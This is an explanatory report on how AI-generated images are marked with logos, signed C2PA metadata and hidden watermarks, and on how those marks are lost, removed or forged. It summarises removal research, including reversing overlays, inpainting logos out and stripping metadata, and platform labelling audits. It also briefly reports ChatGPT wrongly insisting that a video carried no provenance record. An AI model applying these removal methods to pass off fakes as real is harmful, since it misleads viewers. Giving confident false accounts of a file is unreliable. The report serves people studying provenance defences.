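# Removing watermarks from AI-generated images, and the market for removal tools

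## The three kinds of mark on AI images and how each is checked

Companies that run AI image generators mark their images so that people and software can later tell where they came from. They use three kinds of mark: a logo drawn on the image, signed data stored in the file, and a pattern hidden in the pixels. Each kind can be removed. Some marks are lost by accident when a person takes a screenshot or a website recompresses an upload. People also remove marks on purpose, and a market has developed for tools that do this. Lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere have begun to require such marks, so it matters how well they withstand removal.

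Papermakers in thirteenth-century Italy made watermarks with wire moulds that left the sheet thinner in places, so the design showed when the paper was held to the light. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces the idea from there to the early 1990s, when digital watermarks appeared as a defence against copying, and to the field's revival in the 2020s as image generators and language models spread. Google's count of items carrying its hidden watermark was over 20 billion in November 2025, according to *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). By May 2026 it had passed 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026).

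### One picture with all three marks

An image made in December 2026 with Gemini, Google's AI assistant, carries three marks if the app's watermark setting is on. The first is a small, visible star-shaped logo. The second is a record in the file that follows C2PA, an industry standard for cryptographically signed provenance metadata. Apps show this record to users as Content Credentials. The third is SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, which is in the pixels. The setting controls only the logo, and Android Authority reports that SynthID and the C2PA data stay in the image whether it is on or off.

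The star is a visible watermark, a logo or caption that tells viewers AI made an image or video. Viewers can check for it by eye, but many people may not know what the star means. It is weak evidence that an image is AI-generated, because anyone with an image editor can paste a star onto a real photograph. A missing star doesn't prove that an image is real, either. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) points out that Google made the star optional in August 2026 and that ChatGPT's images carry no visible watermark.

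Provenance metadata is data stored in the image file, outside the picture, that records how the image was made. Black Forest Labs' *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs* describes the C2PA form as a digitally signed record "cryptographically bound to an image file". Roughly, the generator records which tool made the image and when, computes a short digest of the image data, and signs all of this with a private key the company keeps secret. Other software can check the signature against the company's public certificate. If somebody later changes the picture without updating the record, the digest no longer matches and the check fails.

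So a valid record for the flooded station proves that Google signed this statement about this file. That is good evidence of where the file came from, though its accuracy depends on the signer's honesty. A failed check is harder to interpret. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini may call credentials invalid because somebody tampered with the history, or because the record follows an older version of the standard, comes from a product that is not on the approved list, or contains a bug. A missing record is the weakest evidence, since taking a screenshot produces a file without one.

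A platform can miss an intact AI label if it doesn't support the label's metadata format. Besides C2PA, an image can carry a plain, unsigned text field for AI origin, which anyone can edit. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains that field. Its *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) describes a March 2026 study in which LinkedIn seemed to read C2PA and ignore the plain field, while Instagram seemed to do the reverse. Pinterest checked both but detected only OpenAI's version of the C2PA data and missed Google's.

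The third kind of mark is the hidden watermark, a pattern in the pixels that people cannot see and only a matching detector can find. The public can check about ten images a day for SynthID in the Gemini app, and Quartz (2026) reports that Google is adding the check to its search engine and to the Chrome browser. OpenAI's images also carry SynthID, but Gemini detects only the marks on Google's own images, and OpenAI's checking page covers only OpenAI's, so a person with an image of unknown origin has to check it with each company separately.

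A hit means that one of the company's models made or edited all or part of the image, but it doesn't show how much. A real photograph of the station with a sky repainted by Gemini can produce the same result as an image of a station that never existed. According to its help page, OpenAI's signals don't show how much AI contributed to an image, who made the image, or whether it is accurate.

The companies disagree about what it means when a check finds no mark. Google tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID, Google's AI did not create or edit the image. Meta says its tools are "unlikely" to have processed it, according to Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) declines to draw any firm conclusion, because people and platforms can strip the signals. OpenAI is right, because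 a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, as Google acknowledges further down its help page, so failing to find one can't rule out Google's AI.

### Marks added afterwards and marks built in

A hidden watermark can be added to a picture at two stages, and the stage affects removal. Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds noise to real pictures and the model learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the user's prompt, until an image is left. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

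The simpler approach is to alter the pixels after the generator has finished. Meta's researchers call this post-hoc watermarking, and it works on the output of any model or on a photograph. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes two common versions. One changes pixel values directly, for instance in the last binary digit, where the eye can't notice. The other changes the image's frequency components, which image compression also works on. This takes more computation, but the mark survives more changes to the image. SynthID is probably post-hoc too, because OpenAI could hardly have adopted it so readily for its own models if it depended on the inner workings of Google's.

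The alternative is to add the mark during generation. Fernandez adapts the generating model so that every image it makes is marked. Another method plants a chosen pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. That noise largely determines the picture's composition, so the mark ends up in the layout rather than in tiny pixel changes, and researchers call it a semantic watermark. Detection is slow because the detector has to run the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise. But disturbing a few pixels damages this kind of mark much less.

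### Detection as a statistical test

A detector gets a reading from every image, marked or not, so its designer has to decide when a reading matches the watermark too closely to be luck. For example, a hidden watermark might be a string of 48 bits (zeros and ones). The detector reads 48 bits from the image and counts how many agree with its key, the string that marked images should contain.

An unmarked picture contains no message, so each bit it yields is in effect a coin toss with an even chance of agreeing. On average 24 of the 48 will match. The chance that at least $t$ of them match is

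$$P(\text{matches} \ge t) = \frac{1}{2^{48}} \sum_{k=t}^{48} \binom{48}{k}.$$

For $t = 41$ this comes to about 3 in 10 million. If the designer sets the threshold at 41, that is the false-alarm rate: the share of unmarked images that the detector wrongly reports as marked. (Real detectors aren't perfect coin-tossers. Some images may push the reading one way, so a careful developer also measures the rate on a large set of unmarked pictures.)

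The threshold is this strict because there are so many pictures to check. Fernandez cites an estimate that people shared 3.2 billion images online every day in 2020. If none of them carried the mark, a detector with a threshold of 41 would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them a day. With a threshold of 35, it would flag over 3 million.

But a strict threshold also makes the mark easier to remove. An undamaged copy of the flooded station matches on all 48 bits, so an edit has to flip 8 of them to bring the match below a threshold of 41, and 14 to bring it below a threshold of 35. The last column below shows the detection rate, which is the share of marked images that the detector still reports as marked, after an edit that has a one in five chance of flipping each bit, independently of the others.

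| Matches required (of 48) | False-alarm rate | Flipped bits needed to escape | Detection rate after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 92% |
| 38 | 3 in 100,000 | 11 | 64% |
| 41 | 3 in 10 million | 8 | 23% |
| 45 | 7 in 100 billion | 4 | under 1% |

The edit is the same in every row, but the share of pictures that escape detection goes from 8% to nearly all of them as the rule for calling a picture "marked" changes. A claim that a watermark survives an edit therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. According to an OpenAI help page, the detector for its text watermark catches 69.0% of marked passages in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian at a false-alarm rate of 1%, before any strengthening of the mark. The page has no such figures for images.

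### Which services apply which marks

As of December 2026, the big American companies have not settled on a common set of marks. Google and OpenAI now both use C2PA and SynthID, though OpenAI makes exceptions for a few older API models that it is about to retire. Coverage also varies when customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) describes Content Seal, a hidden watermark on images that the Muse Image model makes in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. Muse Image also runs in Instagram Stories and WhatsApp, but the announcement does not claim that images made there carry the watermark. Engadget found Content Seal incompatible with both SynthID and C2PA.

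The evidence for the others is thinner, and none of it comes from the companies' own pages. The claim that xAI's Grok embeds C2PA data rests on one small technology site, Roboin's *No external tools needed* (2026). IPTC's undated notice, *Midjourney and Shutterstock AI sign up*, records Midjourney's promise to write the plain IPTC field, but it does not show whether the company's files contain that field today. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the only Chinese company in the table. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, describes a ByteDance detector that looks for C2PA data and hidden watermarks in output from apps such as CapCut and Dreamina.

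| Service | Visible watermark | Provenance metadata | Hidden watermark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | Optional, except where law requires it | C2PA | SynthID | Android Authority, TechRadar |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | None | C2PA | SynthID | OpenAI, TechRadar |
| Meta (Muse Image) | None | Plain IPTC field on Meta AI images in March 2026; unclear for Muse Image | Content Seal | Meta, Engadget, IPTC |
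| xAI (Grok) | Unclear | C2PA, on one report | Unclear | Roboin |
| Midjourney | None | Plain IPTC field, as promised | Unclear | Android Authority, IPTC |
| ByteDance (CapCut, Dreamina) | Unclear | C2PA | Yes, ByteDance's detector looks for one | EBU Spotlight |

Marking is less consistent outside the best-known image generators. Before the European rules applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used generators and judged that 38% had adequate machine-readable marks and 8% adequately labelled deep fakes.

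### Loss, removal and forging

People can remove a mark unintentionally when they crop an image to fit a post or use an app that converts the file. Meta's announcement promised that Content Seal stays intact when people crop an image. Reuters tested this on 40 Muse Image pictures, in a report that GDN Online carried, by cropping them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta's detector verified all 40 originals but missed 55% of the cropped versions. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal. Forty pictures is a small sample, but people make this kind of edit every day.

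Deliberate removal may involve the same crop as accidental loss, but the person knows about the mark and chooses edits to defeat it while keeping the picture usable. For accidental loss, the useful measure is an average over the edits people ordinarily make. That average doesn't show how well a mark resists deliberate removal, because a remover will use whichever method works best and can check the result with a public detector, then try again if the mark is still there.

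Forging a mark means adding it to content that the mark's supposed source did not make. This takes no skill with the visible star or the plain IPTC field. A C2PA signature is much harder to fake because the forger lacks the company's private key, but the forger may not need that key. An editing program can validly sign a record that mentions only a human's edits to an AI-made picture, while the pixels still hold the hidden watermark. The signature and watermark checks then both pass despite contradicting each other, because neither uses the other's result. Against forgery, the strict threshold for hidden watermarks helps the defender, since a forger must get 41 bits right instead of 35. A forger who succeeds can make a genuine photograph of a flooded station test as AI-made, which lets anyone embarrassed by the flood dismiss the picture as fake.

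## How a visible logo or caption is erased

Fernandez considers hidden watermarks riskier to attack than visible logos because people can see when a logo is gone but not when a hidden watermark is. The concerns with removing a logo are how much work it takes and how good the picture looks afterwards.

### Cropping

The easiest way to remove a logo is to crop it out. Suppose the image of the flooded station measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the logo fills an 80-pixel square in the bottom right corner. Cropping 80 pixels off the bottom removes the logo along with the rest of that strip, which is 8% of the picture. Few viewers would notice that some of the floodwater was missing.

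Cropping doesn't work when the logo covers an essential part of the picture, such as a face. Some stock photo agencies stretch their logo across the whole online preview of each photograph they license, so no crop can avoid it.

### Reversing the overlay

The agencies' logos are semi-transparent, since customers have to see the photograph to decide whether to buy it. Software makes the marked picture by mixing the logo into the original, pixel by pixel:

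$$J = aW + (1-a)I$$

Here $J$ is the marked pixel, $W$ the logo, $I$ the original and $a$ the logo's opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Anyone who knows $W$ and $a$ can solve for the original:

$$I = \frac{J - aW}{1-a}$$

The formula's result can be inexact because image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a white logo, with the value 255, covers an original pixel of 100 at $a = 0.5$, the mixture is 177.5 and the file stores 178. The formula then gives $(178 - 127.5)/0.5 = 101$, which is one level too bright, and nobody will notice. At $a = 0.9$ the mixture is 239.5, the file stores 240, and the formula gives $(240 - 229.5)/0.1 = 105$. The rounding error is half a level both times, but dividing by $1-a$ doubles it in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second.

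At $a = 0.9$, the 256 possible original values map to about 26 stored values, so roughly ten different originals produce the same marked pixel. At $a = 1$, $J$ equals $W$ whatever was underneath, and the formula divides by zero. Nothing under a solid logo can be recovered, so the remover has to invent the missing content.

An error in estimating the logo does more harm than rounding. If the remover's estimate of $W$ is 2 levels too high, the recovered pixel is 2 levels too dark at $a = 0.5$ and 18 levels too dark at $a = 0.9$.

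The hard part was finding $W$ and $a$, because a single picture gives only one equation per pixel for three unknowns. In 2017, an expert using Photoshop might take several minutes to remove one logo by hand, according to *Making Visible Watermarks More Effective* (Dekel and Rubinstein, 2017). *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks* (Dekel, Rubinstein and two Google colleagues, 2017) showed that the agencies had made it possible to work out $W$ and $a$ by putting the same logo on millions of previews.

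The method starts from edges, the places where brightness changes sharply. Unrelated photographs rarely have a strong edge at the same spot, but the logo's edges recur in every picture. The program lines the pictures up and takes the median edge at each spot, so the photographs largely cancel out and the logo's outline remains. It then searches each picture for that outline, realigns the pictures, and repeats the estimate. Two or three rounds are enough.

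Next, the program must separate the logo's colour from its opacity. Dark patches help, because where the original is black, the marked pixel contains only the logo. Even so, $K$ colour pictures give only $3K$ equations for $3K + 4$ unknowns at each pixel: three colour values for each original, three for the logo, and the opacity. The program makes up for the missing equations by assuming that the photographs don't change sharply along the logo's outline.

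Dekel and colleagues worked out the Fotolia logo from 285 previews and the Adobe Stock logo from 422. The Adobe Stock logo took 33 minutes to work out, and removing it then took 18 seconds per picture. They estimated the opacity $a$ of four agencies' logos at between 0.17 and 0.45, a range in which dividing by $1-a$ less than doubles an error. An AI company's semi-transparent logo would be more vulnerable than the agencies' logos, since anyone with an account can generate as many marked examples as they need.

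They also tested whether small differences between copies of the logo would stop the method. Placing the logo at random positions made almost no difference. On one test logo, a score for structural error (zero means a perfect copy) rose from 0.038 to 0.039. Random changes in opacity raised it to 0.063. Bending the logo by a different random amount in each picture, by at most one pixel, raised it to 0.085 and left visible traces of the logo, although the warp was too small for viewers to notice. A half-pixel warp raised the score only to 0.059, so bending was clearly more effective than changing opacity only at the larger size.

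Warping the watermark makes it harder to erase because the remover has to work out a separate distortion for every picture, and any misalignment leaves faint traces of its outline. Dekel and Rubinstein did not promise that the defence would last.

### Inventing what the logo covered

Inpainting discards the pixels under the logo and fills the hole with content that fits the surroundings. The technique is old, but in 2017 it still required a person to outline the mark and handled large areas badly. Image generators have made it far better, because a model trained on millions of pictures can fill in a plausible sleeve, brick wall or stretch of water. Fernandez gives an example of free software removing a visible watermark in under ten seconds.

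This means the remover no longer needs to know the logo's colour and opacity or have other copies of it. One picture and the mark's rough location are enough, and a solid logo is no harder to replace than a faint one of the same size. The text prompt that steers the generator may not matter much either. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) tried ten different prompts, and the mark disappeared with all of them.

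*Support-guided OOD Removal with Diffusion* (Kheirandish and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared inpainting with two other approaches and found that inpainting loses accuracy. The other approaches were SLBR, a program trained on pairs of marked and clean pictures, and the paper's own method, SORD, which needs only the logo's location and a diffusion model trained on clean pictures. SORD begins with inpainting, subtracts the result from the marked picture to estimate the logo, uses that estimate to correct the filled area, and repeats. The scores below measure, in decibels, how close the area under the logo came to the original. An increase of ten decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

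| Test pictures | Logo left in place | Inpainting alone | SLBR | SORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13.5 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 27.8 |
| Ten classes of everyday images | 13.6 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 26.4 |
| Standard logo-removal test set | 22.6 | 17.1 | 31.6 | 25.1 |

In the last row, inpainting alone scored worse than leaving the logo in place. The logos in that set are semi-transparent, so the marked pixels still hold much of the original image, which inpainting discards. The program trained on such logos did best on this set. On faces, which are easier to predict, inpainting alone nearly matched SORD.

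*Bridging Knowledge Gap Between Image Inpainting and Large-Area Visible Watermark Removal* (Leng, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with larger and more opaque logos. Its method adds two branches to an existing inpainting model to feed it whatever background still shows through the mark. On 10,000 test pictures, the original model's pixel values under the logo were off by about 45 levels out of 255, and the combined model's were off by 18. The combined model needed only a rough outline of the logo. In a comparison using 27 real marked pictures from the internet, 46 people preferred its results to those of two earlier removers for 24 of the pictures. The comparison doesn't show whether people would have spotted the edit without being told about it.

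These scores measure how close the result is to the original, which matters to someone stealing a photograph, who wants the real picture back. It matters much less to someone passing off an AI-generated image of a flooded station as news. The station never existed and nobody has an unmarked original to compare, so inpainted water that looks plausible is as good as the water the generator first drew. The scores therefore understate how well inpainting works for this purpose.

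### Following a logo through video

In a video, unlike a single picture, a program can recover what a logo covers from other frames. If the camera or the subject moves, the patch of wall behind the logo in one frame is visible in another, and the program can copy it across. Programs for removing television logos already did this in the 2000s. *Hint, Not Hole* (2026) describes newer tools that carry visible content from frame to frame and use a diffusion model to generate whatever no frame shows.

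No fixed crop can remove a moving logo, and the remover has to find the logo again whenever it moves. But each move also uncovers the background it was hiding, which software can then copy into the frames where it was covered. A logo that stays in one corner of a shot from a fixed camera hides the same patch throughout, so the software has nothing to copy. A moving logo is also more annoying for viewers, since it may cross the subject.

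OpenAI put a moving logo on videos from Sora 2, the video generator it released on September 30, 2025. Within three weeks, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, reported a test for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They uploaded a Sora video to a free removal website and got back a copy without the logo in about four minutes. Sora typically took up to five minutes to make a ten-second clip. The copy was slightly blurred where the logo had been, but they judged that it could still fool an unsuspecting viewer.

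When asked about this, OpenAI pointed to its other measures, including C2PA data and internal search tools that can trace a video back to Sora. It did not address how easily the logo could be removed.

The blur left by that one tool in October 2025 probably reflects the tool's limits more than what was possible at the time. *EraserDiT* (2025), from a few months earlier, describes removing large objects from high-definition video with a lot of motion. Captions have also become easier to remove. Earlier programs had to locate the text in each frame before filling it in, and any letter they missed stayed on screen. *CLEAR* (2026) and *SEDiT* (2026) skip that step and turn the captioned video directly into a clean one. *SEDiT* works through long videos in chunks with no input from the user.

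A faint blur is also a much weaker clue than a logo, and many viewers seem to have missed even the logo. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters. All three still had the Sora mark as they spread, but they drew millions of views and convinced many of the people who shared or commented on them.

### Marks designed to resist removal

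Designers can make a logo larger, vary it from copy to copy, choose its position to suit the picture, or spread it over the whole image.

Erasing a larger mark means filling in more of the image. *MarkCleaner* (2026) presents a tool for removing hidden watermarks that can also erase a logo if the user outlines it, but it does worse on large, unbroken marks because it was trained on small, scattered gaps. Leng and colleagues trained on large logos and got good results, so making a mark larger seems to delay removal more than prevent it. A larger mark also hides more of the picture from honest users.

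Varying the mark has almost no downside for the user, because viewers can't see a one-pixel warp. But the warp protects only against reversing the overlay, which requires knowing the logo's exact shape. Inpainting, the method people are now most likely to use, discards everything inside the logo's outline whether or not it is warped, so the best defence of 2017 does little against it.

A visible mark's position can make it harder to erase by inpainting. In *Beyond Invisibility*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a program that runs an inpainting model to restore the picture, moves the mark to where the restoration is worse, and repeats this many times. A penalty on size keeps the mark from growing to cover the image. The marks ended up on fine detail, such as foliage or the boundary between hair and background.

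Two removal programs that have to find the mark themselves returned the pictures almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues suspect that their marks, handwritten digits and initials, looked too unlike the logos those programs had trained on. If so, retraining might fix the problem. A person can always point out the mark by hand, and they also tested that case by giving a diffusion-based inpainting program the exact location. On faces with a digit as the mark, inpainting brought the picture 13.5 decibels closer to the original when the position was random and 11.6 decibels closer when the watermarking program chose it. On more varied photographs, the corresponding gains were 9.6 and 8.6 decibels. Careful placement made the restoration somewhat less accurate but didn't prevent it.

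Even that benefit is mostly for photographers. In one test picture, the mark covered a small lizard next to a larger one, and two inpainting programs both painted out the small lizard, treating it as part of its neighbour. A photographer would consider that picture ruined, but someone who saw only the edited version would have no reason to think a second lizard was missing. The same is true of a detail lost from a fake. Meanwhile, users who leave the mark on have the most detailed part of their image covered.

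The remaining option is to cover the whole image. A solid mark would be impossible to reverse, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it would also hide the picture. A semi-transparent mark keeps the picture readable, but the term $(1-a)I$ in the overlay equation, which keeps the original visible, also lets software recover it. Two of the agencies in the 2017 study, 123RF and Can Stock, had logos that spanned the entire preview at opacities of about 0.2, and Dekel and colleagues removed both. A company could raise the opacity, but customers who want a usable picture would then have more reason to look for an official way to turn the mark off.

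Some researchers have more hope for a different kind of visible mark, a pattern that a neural network learns to spread through the picture. *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior* (Liang, Li and Sun, 2025) reports that such marks held up better than fainter ones against attackers who don't know how the watermark works. Its main example, StegaStamp, is meant to be hidden but is strong enough to show as slight shifts in colour. About a tenth of StegaStamp's changes to pixel values exceed 16 levels, while for the faintest method tested, about a tenth exceed 3 levels.

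They ran nine attacks on 2,000 photographs and 2,000 AI-made images, and looked for the best-quality result that escaped the detector. Most attacks either failed on many of the StegaStamp images or badly damaged the picture. One, which adds noise and has a diffusion model rebuild the image, removed StegaStamp well enough to get past the detector, but every attack left visible flaws. Liang and colleagues argue that this may be enough against misinformation, because a fake would either set off the detector or look tampered with.

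There is some reason to expect the result to carry over to newer generators. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) argues that a diffusion model treats whatever people can't see as noise and drops it when it rebuilds a picture. By the same logic, the model should be more likely to keep a visible pattern, because it looks like part of the content.

But that holds only for a model meant to reproduce the whole picture. An editor that is given the logo's location, or trained to erase captions, is meant to remove the mark, so the finding does not make an ordinary logo any safer. Whether patterns spread through the whole image are protected is still an open question. Liang and colleagues used a rebuilding attack from 2023, and their argument depends on the flaws it left behind. If a newer model can rebuild the picture cleanly and still evade the detector, viewers will see no sign of the attack.

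## How provenance metadata is lost

Deleting provenance metadata doesn't smear or blur the picture, and it takes no special software. A screenshot is enough, and many people who lose the metadata probably never knew the file had any. C2PA's designers built its metadata to withstand alteration rather than deletion.

### What the signature protects

The coalition that maintains the C2PA standard calls the record a manifest. In version 2.3 of its specification, which C2PA (2026) released in January, a manifest consists of separate statements called assertions. One might name the tool that made the image and another might list later edits. At least one must tie the record to the file, usually with a hash, which is the short digest mentioned earlier. The generator also hashes each assertion, collects those hashes in a list called the claim, and signs the claim with the company's private key:

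$$h = H(\text{image data}), \qquad C = \{H(A_1), H(A_2), \dots\}, \qquad s = \text{Sign}(C)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $A_1$ is the assertion that contains $h$, $A_2$ onward are the other assertions, $C$ is the claim and $s$ is the signature. If somebody repaints the water in the image of the flooded station, the image data no longer hashes to $h$. If they put the new hash into $A_1$, $A_1$ no longer matches its hash in $C$. If they also correct $C$, the signature no longer matches it, and they can't make a new one in the company's name without the company's key.

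Deleting the whole record avoids all of these checks, because checking software can then report only that it found no credentials. A checker could deter deletion only by treating a missing record as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this would require records on all content, including real photographs. Until all content has them, such a checker would mostly flag the work of honest photographers.

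C2PA's protection against changes also has gaps. In 2024, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* said that people could remove C2PA data but could not easily fake or alter it. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) were much less confident after analysing the standard's security in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. The standard lets a device leave parts of a file out of the hash, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left out the location. The researchers changed the location in one of the phone's photos, and a checking program that the coalition had approved displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced the timestamp on a signed image.

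In another example, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, while a rival tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. So a valid record is good evidence, but weaker than the mathematics of the signature suggests.

A provenance record can fail verification even if nobody has changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of C2PA that passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

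### From the generator to a social platform

Suppose somebody makes the flooded station image with an AI generator and wants to share it. The file contains the provenance record if the service added one and the user downloads the file unchanged. The record can be lost even during the download. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports a quick test of Sora, which OpenAI has since discontinued. Sora's download button saved a file with the record, but the browser's "Save as" command saved one without it. In *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user who tested other Sora downloads found C2PA data only in those without the visible logo, so some Sora files may never have contained a record.

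A screenshot of an image does not keep its provenance metadata, because the phone or computer saves the pixels on its screen as a new file and copies no metadata from the original.

A messaging app preserves the provenance record if it passes the original file on unchanged, as many do when the user attaches it as a document. But many apps shrink photos to save data, which creates a new file, usually without the record. Even if the app copied the record over, its hash would match only the original file, so the shrunken copy would fail the check and appear to have been tampered with.

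Social platforms have the same problem because they typically convert each upload into several sizes. A platform can read the record when the image is uploaded and show its own label, which then doesn't depend on the metadata. It can also sign a new record for the converted copy and include the old record as part of the image's history, which the C2PA specification allows. Only the new record helps someone who downloads the picture and wants to check it elsewhere.

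### One Sora video on eight platforms

In October 2025, eight large platforms did neither of these things properly. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora and confirmed that its C2PA record named OpenAI as the issuer and generative AI as the method. They then posted it to each platform with the default settings.

None of the eight platforms kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a notice that viewers had to open the video's description to find. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. Google, which owns YouTube, is on the C2PA coalition's steering committee, as are Meta and LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft.

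TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, so not every platform had broken a promise. The test used a single clip, so it can't show how often each platform labels AI videos. It is much better evidence on whether platforms preserve the record, because all eight removed it from a file known to have one.

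### Records that platforms receive and ignore

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran its first audit of AI labelling in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tools.

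For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before. The table combines Indicator's overall rates with the breakdown by generator that IPTC published.

| Platform | OpenAI content | Google content | Meta AI content | Share labelled overall |
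|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | All | All | None | 67% |
| Pinterest | All | None | Labelled | 67% |
| YouTube | All | Unclear | None | About 50% |
| TikTok | Unclear | Unclear | None | About a third |
| Instagram | Apparently none | Apparently none | Some | 14% (15 of 105) |

LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score for different reasons. LinkedIn missed Meta's images, which had only the plain IPTC field. Pinterest missed Google's C2PA data, which is more complex than OpenAI's and follows a different version of the standard. If Indicator used about as much content from each of the three companies, a platform that missed one company's content entirely would score 67%.

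This pattern suggests that many labels were missing for reasons other than stripping. Pinterest labelled Meta's images, so the plain field was evidently still in the files at upload. LinkedIn most likely received the same field and ignored it. That is easier to fix than a lost record, because LinkedIn would only have to read one more kind of metadata. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds so that a platform needs to support only one.

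Some platforms may also read the record without telling users. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. People who check a file themselves can also be misled. When The Decoder asked ChatGPT about a video that contained a C2PA record, the chatbot confidently answered that there was none. A user who believed this might have concluded that somebody had removed the record.

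Other missing labels are harder to explain. Before its first audit, Indicator cropped the moving logo out of a Sora video of a fake fire and posted the result on Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube, and none of them labelled it. The platforms may have ignored the provenance metadata, or the editing program may have dropped it before the upload. The second audit found that labelling also depended on the device used to upload, possibly because some phones or apps convert the file before it reaches the platform. To find out whether the metadata was ignored or already missing, a tester has to check the exact file that the platform receives.

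Both audits also used images whose provenance records had not been deliberately removed. Somebody trying to deceive people could delete the record before posting, by taking a screenshot or using one of the many websites that offer to remove it. The platforms therefore probably label deceptive images less often than the audits found.

### Using the picture to find a lost record

When a file has lost its provenance record, a platform may still be able to find a copy. The C2PA specification allows for this with a "soft binding", a link based on how the picture looks instead of on the file's exact bits. The link can be a hidden watermark or a fingerprint, which is a list of numbers that software computes from the picture. The fingerprint stays nearly the same when somebody recompresses or slightly crops the picture, and it can't be erased from the image because it doesn't have to be stored there.

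*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a scheme by Collomosse and Parsons that uses both:

1. The generator hides a short identifier in the pixels as a watermark and stores a copy of the signed record online, with the picture's fingerprint inside.
2. When a copy turns up without its record, software reads the identifier and looks it up in a shared ledger, which gives the address of the stored record.
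3. The software computes the fingerprint of the copy and compares it with the one in the record. If they are too far apart, it rejects the match.

The third step is needed because people can forge hidden watermarks. Somebody might copy the identifier from the flooded station image onto a genuine photograph of a politician, and the lookup would return a record of an AI-made image. The two pictures have very different fingerprints, so the check should catch this. It is likely to be less reliable when the pictures look alike, for example when the forger has changed one small detail.

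Recovery can fail wherever the hidden watermark fails, and it asks more of the watermark than detection does. The detector in the earlier 48-bit example needed only 41 correct bits to report that the mark was present. An identifier is useless if it points to the wrong record, so all of its bits must come out right. After an edit that flips each bit with a one in five chance, the detector still reported 23% of marked images, but the chance that all 48 bits survive is

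$$0.8^{48} \approx 0.00002,$$

or about 1 in 45,000. Designers can use some of the bits to correct errors in the others, but this shortens the identifier. At that error rate, information theory limits a 48-bit mark to about 13 bits of reliable content, enough to tell apart roughly 10,000 images. Numbering the 100 billion items that Google has marked would take 37 bits. A longer watermark could hold more, and everyday edits may flip fewer bits, but a mark that is still detectable can easily be too damaged to lead anywhere.

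AI editing is a particular worry for methods that rely on the picture itself, including fingerprints, and *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends treating diffusion-based editing as a stress test for them. An image that passes through several tools may also collect several hidden watermarks, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that detection errors increase if it collects too many.

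A recovered record proves less than an intact one. A recompressed copy will not match the original hash, so the software can establish only that the copy looks like the image in the record. It can't rule out that someone changed a few pixels. For this reason, the C2PA specification forbids using a soft binding in place of the hash. Still, a close match would usually be enough for a viewer who wants to know whether the flooded station came from an AI generator.

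The scheme also needs somebody to keep the stored records available, and most companies have so far adopted more limited measures. OpenAI presents SynthID as a signal that remains when the metadata is gone, but detecting it doesn't recover the edit history. TikTok (2025) announced a hidden watermark for videos made with its AI tools because labels can disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. Only TikTok can read that watermark, so it doesn't help viewers on other platforms.

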